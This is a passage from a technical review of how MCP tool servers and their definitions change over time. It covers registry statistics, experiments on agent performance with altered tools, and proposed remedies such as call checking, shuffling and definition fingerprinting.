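Of these 8,900 servers with several versions, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or remote addresses at least once. The servers that changed make up 21% of the whole registry, where most servers had published only one version. The description changed at least once for 36.4% of the servers with several versions, but in at most 13% of the transitions between versions.

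Kraishan reports that 40.6% of the servers with several versions changed silently, meaning that a description or destination changed but the identifiers did not. This figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts any rewritten description, even one with a corrected typo, and about nine in ten of the silently changed servers had rewritten theirs. A much smaller group of 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but nothing in the registry distinguishes a routine move from a takeover.

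Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry through 120 snapshots over 89 days, from April to July 2026. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way and 3.3% changed their description. Three quarters of the servers never changed during the period, and the 5% that changed most accounted for 61% of all changes.

A daily rate of change can therefore be misleading. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If every entry were equally likely to change each day, the share that had changed at least once after 30 days would be

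1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%

The measured share is only a third of that, because the same servers change repeatedly. Bharti estimates that server entries change roughly three to five times as often in their first week as in their tenth.

The two studies give different figures mainly because Kraishan counts only servers with several versions and covers up to eleven months, while Bharti includes servers that never published a second version and covers only three months. Both measure changes to the registry's description of a server, which is limited to 100 characters, so neither shows how often tool definitions change. The registry gives only indirect evidence about the tools. Some entries mention how many tools the server has, and 248 of the 265 changes to that number were increases, which agrees with the growth that Liu, Hu and colleagues found on npm.

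### Changes of wording and changes of function

On 17 June 2026, GitHub (2026) published version 1.4.0 of its MCP server, which changed what happens when a call to `create_repository` leaves out the optional `private` field. Version 1.3.0 creates a public repository in that case, while version 1.4.0 creates a private one. In *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted*, SamMorrowDrums (2026) explains that agents could expose source code by accident under the old default.

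The definition changed too. The old field description was only "Whether repo should be private", so a model had to guess the default. The new description gives the default, which is private. A model that reads it can set `private` to false when the user wants a public repository. A stored call that relies on the old default now creates a private repository instead of a public one, without an error.

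In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) sent calls to both releases of the GitHub server and recorded the requests that each would have made. A call with only a name would have created a public repository in one release and a private repository in the other. When the call set `private` to true, both releases would have created a private repository. Kim and Kang found similar differences between releases of three other servers.

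| Server and releases | What the older release does | What the newer release does | Did the definition change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 | Makes a repository public if the call doesn't say | Makes it private | Yes |
| Azure beta 31 and beta 32 | Turns on public network access if the call doesn't say | Leaves it off | Yes |
| Reference Git 2025.11.25 and 2025.12.18 | Treats a certain argument as a Git option and creates a file | Rejects the argument | No |
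| DBHub 0.22.2 and 0.22.6 | Alters a database that should be read-only | Refuses | No |

In the last two rows, the provider fixed the code and left the definition as it was, so the edit experiments don't test such changes. *ProbeID* (2026) reports a related test of 16 live servers, which received the same calls repeatedly over 77 days. Seven tools began giving different responses, although every server still reported the same version number. Some of those responses may have changed only because the underlying data did.

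Ameur and colleagues found 2,004 changes to existing tools, of which 807 affected only the wording of a tool's description or title. The other 1,197 affected the parameter schema and are harder to classify, because a new schema may or may not come with new behaviour.

Programmers usually call a schema change compatible if every call that was valid before is still valid. Of the 1,197 schema changes, 580 were compatible in this sense, and 412 of those also let the tool accept inputs it hadn't accepted before. One of the 412 was in Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool took a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` field, which lets the agent choose the program that interprets the command. Old calls still work, but an operator's rule about which commands are safe may not hold in a different shell.

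Many of the 412 changes probably matter much less. In 129 of them, for example, the schema began to allow fields that it doesn't list, and the tool may ignore these fields. The researchers judged that at least 76 of the 580 compatible changes added or widened an input that affects what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. Most of these were in two servers. The pilot shows that a compatible update can let a tool do more, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

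A provider can also change which tools it lists without changing what any of them does. When GitHub merged its pull request tools in October 2025, it cut the default list to the most-used groups of tools. GitHub told users that a missing tool had probably been merged into another or removed from the default list. The new list applied to both the remote server and the version people run themselves, so an agent using the remote server could lose a tool without its operator installing anything.

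### Twelve models on altered servers

Many old releases of tool servers no longer work, which makes it hard to measure the effect of updates by running agents on successive real releases. Liu, Hu and colleagues instead had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the code of 123 current servers with 1,272 tools in total. In each round, the model picked one of eleven kinds of change for a server and applied it. Another model, DeepSeek-Chat, generated test calls to check that the altered tools worked.

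The eleven kinds of change follow the patterns in the release histories:

- Four affect whole tools. The model adds a tool, replaces one, removes one and moves its function into another, or adds one and rewords the descriptions of related tools.
- Four affect parameters. The model adds optional parameters, alters limits or types, removes parameters, or changes the set of parameters and the tool's description together.
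- Three affect wording only. The model rewrites the tool's description, the field descriptions or both.

DeepSeek-Chat also wrote 201 tasks for the original servers. On average, a task came with 26 tools and took about four calls. Twelve models attempted the tasks with the original servers and with the versions produced by three and five rounds of changes. DeepSeek-Chat then rated how fully the agent had done each task, from 1 to 10, and rated its planning separately.

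| Model | Original servers | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (reasoning) | 6.40 | 6.13 | 5.72 | −10.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| o3 | 5.79 | 5.23 | 5.07 | −12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 5.20 | 4.96 | −13.4% |
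| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.46 | 4.55 | 4.13 | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

The percentages are relative changes in the average rating, not in the number of tasks failed. GPT-5.4's fall of 13.7% is about one point on the ten-point scale.

The researchers averaged five evaluations of each model. The variation they report implies a standard error of about 0.2 points for the difference between two averages. The falls of about one point for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are much too large to be explained by this variation, but Claude Opus 4.6's fall of 0.38 points is less certain. All the models are older than the strongest ones of autumn 2026.

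The researchers say the weakest models lost nothing because they were already failing most of the tasks. This is plausible for the two that started below 4. It explains Gemma 4's result less well, since Gemma 4 started close to GPT-4o and improved slightly, while GPT-4o had the largest relative loss.

#### Which changes cost the most

The researchers also estimated how much each kind of change altered the ratings, concentrating on GPT-5.4 and the two Claude 4.6 models. Nine of the eleven kinds lowered them. These are the largest losses and the mildest effects:

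| Change | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| Add a tool | −0.96 |
| Add a tool and reword related descriptions | −0.90 |
| Reword a tool's description | −0.81 |
| Remove a tool and move its function into another | −0.13 |
| Remove parameters | +0.08 |
| Replace a tool | +0.10 |

A loss of 0.81 points for rewording is surprisingly large, since these three models lost only 0.8 points on average over all five rounds. This may be partly because, when a server had undergone several kinds of change, the researchers split the total effect equally among them. Suppose a rating fell by two points after a server gained a tool and a reworded description. Each change would be assigned one point of the loss, even if the new tool had caused all of it.

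Claude Opus 4.5 also chose the changes to suit each server, so it is hard to separate the effect of a change from the effect of the server that received it. For example, a server that seemed to need a new description may have had unusual tools. The ranking of the changes is therefore only suggestive, though it agrees with the earlier finding that adding a distractor tool lowers accuracy.

The instructions for rewording a tool's description may also have made the text worse, because they told the model to use only the tool's input and output schemas. If the old description contained a useful fact that the schemas lacked, such as a limit on the length of an email, the new one might leave it out. In the study by Hasan and colleagues, models tried to add missing information to descriptions, and agents mostly did better. The two results needn't conflict, because rewriting from the schemas alone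 can remove information.

### Right tool, wrong plan

The researchers sorted the errors made by GPT-5.4 and the two Claude 4.6 models into six types. Planning errors, such as skipping a necessary step, going in circles or stopping too soon, rose by about 35% on the altered servers. Reasoning errors, such as misreading a tool's result, rose by about the same amount. Unsuitable tool choices and calls that broke the schema did not rise significantly.

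One task shows how a changed description can spoil an agent's plan. The user asks the agent to check the high-speed trains from Beijing to Shanghai next Wednesday morning and add them to a list in a file. With the original server, the agent called `get-tickets` directly, received the trains, and got the top rating.

In the altered version, the description of the `fromStation` field still said that the tool accepts a name or a station code, but now added that another tool, `get-station-code-of-citys`, can look up the code. The agent looked up the codes first and then searched only for trains between two specific stations, so it missed the other trains. Its rating fell to 5.

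The new text is true, and the direct call would still have worked, but mentioning a second tool apparently made an optional step look necessary. The agent called a suitable tool with valid arguments, so a test of single calls might have found nothing wrong.

In a similar task, the user wanted to go from Hangzhou to Beijing, and the altered `get-tickets` had two new optional fields for the lowest and highest price. GPT-5.4 set both to zero, so the search found no trains. The agent repeated the mistake in further calls, and its rating fell from 10 to 4. The change was compatible in the sense used above, since every old call remained valid, but the model no longer wrote the old call.

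The researchers classify this as a reasoning error, although the immediate mistake was a wrong argument. Their figures therefore don't show that argument filling was unaffected, and under different labels more of the increase might have counted as argument errors. The finding that agents did not choose unsuitable tools significantly more often is easier to accept. Many of the other tools in a task probably did different jobs, so the right one may have kept a large lead over them, as in the accuracy tests.

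A third case is less convincing. The description of a tool that fetches web pages changed from "Fetch a URL, support HTML, text, and image" to one that mentioned a "configurable request body". Claude Sonnet 4.6 then requested a search page with invalid options in the address, failed to get the latest research papers and published a page of papers from 2023. The researchers blame the new description, but it doesn't mention search options, and a model can write a faulty address under any description. Without repeated runs of the same task, it is hard to tell whether the new wording caused the failure.

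### The check against real older versions

To test whether real updates have the same effect, Liu, Hu and colleagues gathered 50 older releases that still worked and ran 86 of the tasks on them.

| Model | Current version | Older version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.56 | 6.63 | −12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.33 | 6.47 | −11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.40 | 7.10 | −4.1% |

They take these figures as confirmation that the problems in their experiment also occur with real changes. But agents in the experiment did worse on the later versions of a server, whereas here they did worse on the earlier ones. A user who moved from the older releases to the current ones would have seen GPT-5.4's rating rise by 14%.

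The providers may have improved their servers by adding tools or explaining them better. The tasks also favour the current versions, because DeepSeek-Chat wrote them using the current tools and kept only tasks that it rated at least 9 out of 10 for solvability with those tools. For example, if only the current version of an email server can schedule messages, an agent that has to send an email on Thursday morning will do worse with the older version, however well it reads the definitions.

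The same bias could explain part of the fall in the main experiment. Missing abilities should matter less there, because the altered servers were supposed to keep their functions. But the researchers also tested the tasks with agents on the original servers before accepting them. Tasks that happened to suit the original tools and wording would have passed more easily, and any change to the servers, even a neutral one, could then make those tasks harder. Each model's losses are similar in size in the two comparisons, as one would expect if much of both came from a mismatch between the tasks and the tools.

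Writing a second set of tasks for the altered servers would test this. If agents did worse on those tasks with the original servers, the main cause would be how well the tasks fit the tools. If they again did worse with the altered servers, the changes would be making the tools harder to use.

#### Agents that start afresh

The researchers say the changes disrupted stable workflows, but their agents had no existing workflow to disrupt. In every run, the model received the current definitions and planned the task from the beginning, with no record of how it had used the earlier version. A lower rating therefore means that the altered tools were harder to use for that task, not that the model kept using them the old way.

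Many deployed agents do carry something over, such as a system prompt that names particular tools or examples of past calls. An update could make either one wrong, and the experiment doesn't measure the resulting loss, which could be larger than the one the researchers found. An agent could also do better with experience if its records include what it learned from earlier failures.

The researchers tested three additions to GPT-5.4 on the most heavily altered servers. Making the model reflect on its work raised its rating from 6.24 to 6.60, a separate planning step raised it to 6.52, and a memory of earlier work raised it to 6.71. They conclude that these additions help an agent cope with changed tools, but they report the gains only for the altered servers. The same additions might have raised ratings on the original servers just as much.

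#### How realistic the changes and ratings are

Claude Opus 4.5 had instructions to "Make maximum functional/contextual changes" within each server's existing purpose. Most providers don't aim to change their servers that much. Five rounds of these changes probably alter a server more than five ordinary releases would, though a busy provider might make as many changes in a few months.

To check that the simulated changes were realistic, the researchers measured how similar the changed code was to real updates. On one measure the similarity was 0.63, compared with 0.71 between real updates of the same server and 0.42 between random pairs. On two other measures, the simulated changes resembled real updates slightly more than real updates resembled one another. This is good evidence that the model edits code much as programmers do, but similar code can have very different effects on an agent.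 For example, a single misleading sentence in a field description was enough to spoil the search for trains to Shanghai, though it would hardly affect these similarity scores.

One model wrote the tasks, tested the altered tools and judged the results, but its ratings seem more reliable than that might suggest. Three human experts ranked each agent's runs on the three versions of a server, and the model's rankings correlated with theirs at an average of 0.73 to 0.85, depending on the agent. So people would probably also have rated the runs on the altered servers lower. But the experts ranked runs on the same model-written tasks, so their agreement with the model can't show whether those tasks were fair to the different versions.

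Other researchers are building tests that give them more control over the changes. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, represent an online shop and an airline booking system as graphs and use software to add, remove or alter what each system can do. The software then updates the tools, their schemas and their access to data to match. This should make it easier to tell which tasks each version still supports, and so whether an agent failed because it misread a new definition or because it had lost a tool it needed.

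## What an unannounced edit does to a deployed agent

In the tests on altered servers, every agent read the new definitions before it began its task. But when a provider edits a tool after an agent is deployed, the agent's host may still hold the old definition. Some edits then cause errors that the operator can see, but an edit that only makes the agent more likely to choose another tool causes no such errors.

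### How the new text reaches the model

Under the current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, a host gets an edited definition by sending `tools/list` again. Each reply must include `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds for which the host can treat the list as fresh. The specification's example is 300,000, or five minutes. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls `ttlMs` a hint, and providers may change their tools before that time is up. After that time, the host should fetch the list again when it next needs it.

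Suppose a host fetches its email tools at 9:00 and caches them for up to five minutes, and at 9:02 the provider of `send_email` renames the `to` field to `recipient_id`. At 9:03 a user asks the agent to email Kevin. The host still has the old definition, so the model puts Kevin's address in `to`. If the server no longer accepts that field, it rejects the call. The host may respond to the error by fetching the list early, and the model can then write a correct call. Otherwise, the host should fetch the new definition for the first request after 9:05.

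If the provider had only reworded the description, the 9:03 call would have worked as usual. After 9:05 the model would receive the new text, with no error to signal the change.

Different hosts may switch to the new text at different times. If a server marks its tool list as public, a gateway can store one copy and serve it to many hosts. A host can also keep using an old copy if it fails to fetch a new one. Long lists arrive in pages, each with its own expiry time. If the tools change between two pages, a host may receive a tool twice or miss it entirely, and the model can't call a missing tool until the host has a complete list.

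These delays matter most for remote servers. A server on the user's own machine changes only when someone installs a new release or its start-up command fetches the latest one.

### What a provider has to announce

MCP also has a change notice, but providers don't have to use it. According to Model Context Protocol, a server that has declared support for notices "should" send one when its list of available tools changes. It sends them only to hosts that have asked for them and keep a connection open. The notice doesn't include what changed, so the host has to fetch the new list and compare it with the old one. It is debatable whether rewording one description counts as a change to the list.

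Notices can fail to arrive, too. Many clients and servers have trouble supporting long-lived connections, according to *SEP-2549* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal that introduced the time limits. With MCP's Python SDK, the server's developer has to add a line of code to publish the change (Model Context Protocol, *Subscriptions*). If the connection drops, the SDK neither resends missed notices nor resubscribes automatically (Model Context Protocol, *subscriptions*, client reference page).

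A server built with the PHP kit doesn't automatically send change notices to hosts that use older versions of the protocol, according to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* page for that kit. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, uses an older version unless the user has switched on the July version for that server (Vaughan, 2026, *MCP 2026-07-28*).

Even a prompt notice arrives after the edit. The specification's fields for a tool include no version number or date, and its outline of an update goes straight from the notice to the new list, with no step for a person to review the text. The specification recommends asking users to confirm operations, but a user asked to approve an email to Kevin sees an ordinary call with the right address and has little reason to refuse it.

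Changes to MCP itself come with more warning. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) includes a policy of waiting at least twelve months between deprecating a protocol feature and removing it. Lane (2026) points out in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You* that no similar policy covers a server's tools. In the public registry, a provider can mark a whole server as deprecated but not an individual tool, and the registry has no field for the date the server will stop working.

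Lane found that only about 1.5% of registered servers use the deprecated status. Yet 96.9% of version numbers in the registry follow the recommended format, although nothing enforces it. He concludes that providers mostly follow the guidance they have, but that it doesn't cover tool definitions.

### Visible and invisible failures

An edit can lead to three kinds of bad or unexpected call, and only a rejected call reliably leaves an error.

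| Outcome | Example | Is there an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected call | The model fills in `to`, but the server now requires `recipient_id` | Yes |
| Valid call with a wrong argument | The model enters "Kevin" in `recipient_id` | Only if the server checks the value |
| Valid call to another tool | The model sends the email through a rival service | No |

A rejected call may do little harm if the agent can correct it. Under the specification, hosts should pass errors about invalid inputs to the model, but they can choose whether to pass on errors about tools that no longer exist. Renaming a tool could therefore leave the model without an explanation for the failed call.

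Wrong arguments are harder to notice. When GPT-5.4 set both price limits to zero in the train search described earlier, its calls were valid but returned no trains. A server can check that a recipient's address is in the right format, but it can't check whether the user meant a different person with the same name.

When the model switches to another tool, each call may still be correct, so an operator would have to count the calls to each tool to notice the change.

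The same edit can cause errors at first and later a problem that produces no errors. In the 9:02 example, the new parameter name causes rejected calls until the host fetches the new definition. An operator might think the problem is over when the errors stop, but the model may now be avoiding the renamed tool.

### A thousand emails

Suppose an agent has two interchangeable email tools and sends 500 of every 1,000 emails through each. The provider of one tool renames its `to` field as `recipient_id` and adds no field description. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a tool with this field name got 1% to 10% of the calls. At those rates, the renamed field would leave its tool sending 10 to 100 of the next 1,000 emails, and 400 to 490 requests would move to the other tool.

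All 1,000 emails still go out, so users have no reason to complain and the error log stays empty. But the operator may be worse off if the other service charges more or stores messages in a country the operator's rules prohibit. If that service has a limit of 600 emails a day, the agent may start getting errors from a tool that nobody has edited.

How many requests move depends on the details of the edit. When Li and colleagues gave both tools field descriptions, the renamed tool kept 40% to 50% of the calls. In that case, at most 100 requests would move.

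The number of requests that move also depends on the order of the list. The tests put each tool first half the time, but a real host may always use the same order. Suppose the renamed tool is always first and used to get 920 of the 1,000 requests. In the tests, a tool with the new name got at most 20% of the calls when it was first, so it would keep at most 200 requests and at least 720 would move. If the renamed tool is always second and used to get 80 requests, at most 80 can move.

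#### Without the second tool

The shares of 1% to 10% don't apply if the agent has only one email tool. The model can call that tool, ask the user for more information or reply without sending anything. If it interprets `recipient_id` correctly, all 1,000 emails go through the same service as before.

The closest test, by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, mostly involved filling in a call to a single listed tool. After parameters were renamed and reordered, the model gave two fewer correct answers out of 300, or about 7 per 1,000, which could easily be chance. Far fewer requests are affected than with two tools, but each failure may now mean that an email never arrives.

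The second tool might also be one that only saves drafts. A fall from 50% to between 1% and 10% means the new name divided the tool's odds of being chosen by between 9 and 99. If the odds of the model choosing the right tool were 999 to 1 before the change, they would fall to between 111 to 1 and 10 to 1. About 9 to 90 emails in 1,000 would then be saved as drafts, again without an error. This assumes the new name has the same effect on the odds in both settings, which nobody has tested.

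Lane argues that agents cope easily with a field renamed from `qty` to `quantity`, a change that would break an ordinary program. The single-tool result supports him. But when the list includes a rival tool, an agent may respond to the new name by calling the rival instead, and the provider who made the edit then loses the call.

### Checking and repairing calls

Chattopadhyay and colleagues built software that checks each call, before it runs, for a valid tool name, all the required inputs and the right structure. If a call fails this check, the model gets the task again with its faulty call, a list of the errors and a short summary of the tool, and has to write a new call to the same tool. If the faulty call named no tool, the model first picks one from the list.

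In the main tests with edited definitions, this raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on DICE-BENCH and from 58.0% to 80.5% on BFCL. The researchers ran a separate comparison to find out whether a second attempt alone would have done as well.

| Method | DICE-BENCH | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | 71.3% | 59.0% |
| Second attempt with the same prompt | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Second attempt, told that the call was invalid and given the tool names | 75.3% | 62.5% |
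| Check and repair | 81.3% | 79.5% |

The detailed errors and the restriction to one tool therefore account for most of the gain. Some of that gain is unrelated to the edits. In the main tests, 10 of the 29 calls that the software corrected on DICE-BENCH and 12 of the 45 on BFCL were for items that the model had also failed with the original definitions.

The software had to repair 16% of calls on DICE-BENCH, which increased the number of tokens by 33%, and 32% of calls on BFCL, which increased it by 47%. In a later BFCL run, a repair took 13 seconds on average, or about 3.5 seconds per request averaged over all requests.

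How well the method works also depends on the model. Llama 4 Scout recovered only 1 of the 11 BFCL items it had lost, mainly because it often failed to name a tool. GPT-4o mini had lost little, and its gain from 84% to 86% could be chance.

A call that fits the schema passes the check even if it is wrong. With the edited definitions, 22 of Qwen3.5-9B's 85 wrong calls on DICE-BENCH and 11 of its 84 on BFCL passed. In the email example, the check would catch a call that still uses `to`, but it would miss all of the 400 to 490 requests that moved, because those calls fit the schema.

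### Choosing at random among suitable tools

Blankenstein and colleagues propose taking the final choice away from the model. A small model, Qwen3-14B, lists the tools that can handle the request, and software picks one at random. If the small model always lists both email tools, each gets about 500 of the 1,000 requests, whatever its parameters are called.

The small model was tested on 1,000 requests, each with eight tools, of which two to five were suitable. Of the tools it listed, 99.6% were suitable, but it left out 11% of the suitable tools and listed exactly the right set for only 69% of the requests.

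The omissions matter most when there are few alternatives. When two tools were suitable, the small model listed only one of them for 46% of the requests, which left nothing to choose between. If it always omitted the renamed email tool in those cases, that tool would get about 270 of the 1,000 requests, which is well below 500 but far more than 10 to 100.

With this method, GPT-4.1 mini spread its calls almost evenly in two of the three tool groups whose call shares the paper plots. In the third, one weather tool still got fewer calls than the others. The researchers suggest that the model may have had trouble using that tool even when it was the only one available.

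The method needs an extra model call for each request, and a random choice ignores differences in price, speed and reliability. An even split may suit a marketplace that wants to treat providers fairly, but an operator who prefers one email service would do better to list only that one.

### Separate fields, less praise and labels

Wang tested remedies for promotional text on pairs of tools in which the praised tool's numerical limit was too low for the request. One remedy moved the limit from the prose description to a labelled field, and another did this and also removed the praise. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model picked the tool that could do the job.

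| Listing | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with praise | 49% | 89% |
| Labelled fields with praise | 75% | 87% |
| Labelled fields without praise | 88% | 100% |

Labelled fields helped nano mainly by weakening the effect of praise, since nano picked the right tool in 84% of trials when the descriptions were prose without praise. For mini, only removing the praise helped. The results also varied by task. Switching from prose with praise to fields without praise raised nano's correct choices from 28% to 70% for file management and from 70% to 95% for email.

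Someone would have to check that the figures in the fields are true, and Wang didn't test how well that would work. These changes also wouldn't help a tool that loses calls because of a confusing parameter name.

In his exploratory experiments, Wang put a "Sponsored" label on the tool with the sales-heavy description. This lowered the tool's share by 26 to 34 points for four of the five models, but by only 3 points for DeepSeek-V3, which could be chance. Most of the models still preferred the labelled tool. A warning in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners had a clear effect only on Claude, where it lowered the tool's share by 12 points.

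Someone also has to recognise the text as advertising before it can be labelled. A provider who adds praise to a description without announcing the change is unlikely to label it.

### Varying the order

If a host shuffles the list, no provider gets a lasting advantage from its position in it. In Wang's tests, the first of two identical tools got about 86% of the calls, and shuffling would bring each close to 50% over many requests. Shuffling wouldn't recover the calls lost to `recipient_id`, because the shares of 1% to 10% are already averages over both orders.

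Shuffling doesn't make any single choice better, either. If a model picks an unsuitable tool whenever that tool is in a certain position in the list, shuffling only changes which requests fail.

Shuffling the tool list for every request can also cost money, because it loses much of the saving from prompt caching, in which a model reuses work it has already done on the same opening text. The Model Context Protocol recommends a stable order partly for this reason. A host could instead shuffle the list once at the start of each conversation, which would keep the saving within that conversation.

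### Freezing the text and detecting edits

An operator can detect an edit by storing a fingerprint of each definition, a short code computed from the text that changes if any character does. A proposal, SEP-1766, would require MCP servers to publish such a code for every tool. It was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), and isn't among the changes listed for the July version.

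Some providers already publish a fingerprint voluntarily. Edited's *Versioning & breaking changes* describes one that covers the company's whole tool catalogue, so it can change when someone edits a tool that the customer isn't allowed to call.

A host can also compute fingerprints itself from the tool lists it receives. *Tool Definition Pinning* describes an add-on that stores the definitions a server first provides and detects later changes during the same session. The add-on can't protect against misleading text already in those first definitions.

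Another approach is to sort edits by how disruptive they are. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026) describes a scheme in which the smallest changes take effect without the user knowing, the model mentions new features at a natural pause, and a breaking change makes the model stop and ask the user to reconnect. The weakness of any such scheme is that an edit can leave every old call valid and still change which tool the model picks.

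Operators can also replace a provider's text with their own. According to Lane, Cloudflare lets administrators rename and redescribe tools on servers they don't own. The model then receives the same text even after the provider edits the original, but administrators have to update their text when the tool changes.

None of these sources measures how much detection or freezing helps an agent. A fingerprint shows that the text changed but not whether the change matters, so the operator still has to test the new version. Providers edit their tools often enough that many alerts would probably concern harmless rewording. A fingerprint of the definition also stays the same when a provider changes only the code, as in two of the four cases Kim and Kang found.

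Freezing the old text is also risky, because the server may no longer work as the text describes. An operator who runs the server on their own machine can freeze both the text and the code by staying on one release, but will miss security fixes. With a remote server, the operator can freeze only the text. So even if an organisation approves a fixed version of an agent and records the model, the system prompt and every tool definition, the provider of a remote server can still change what a call does.
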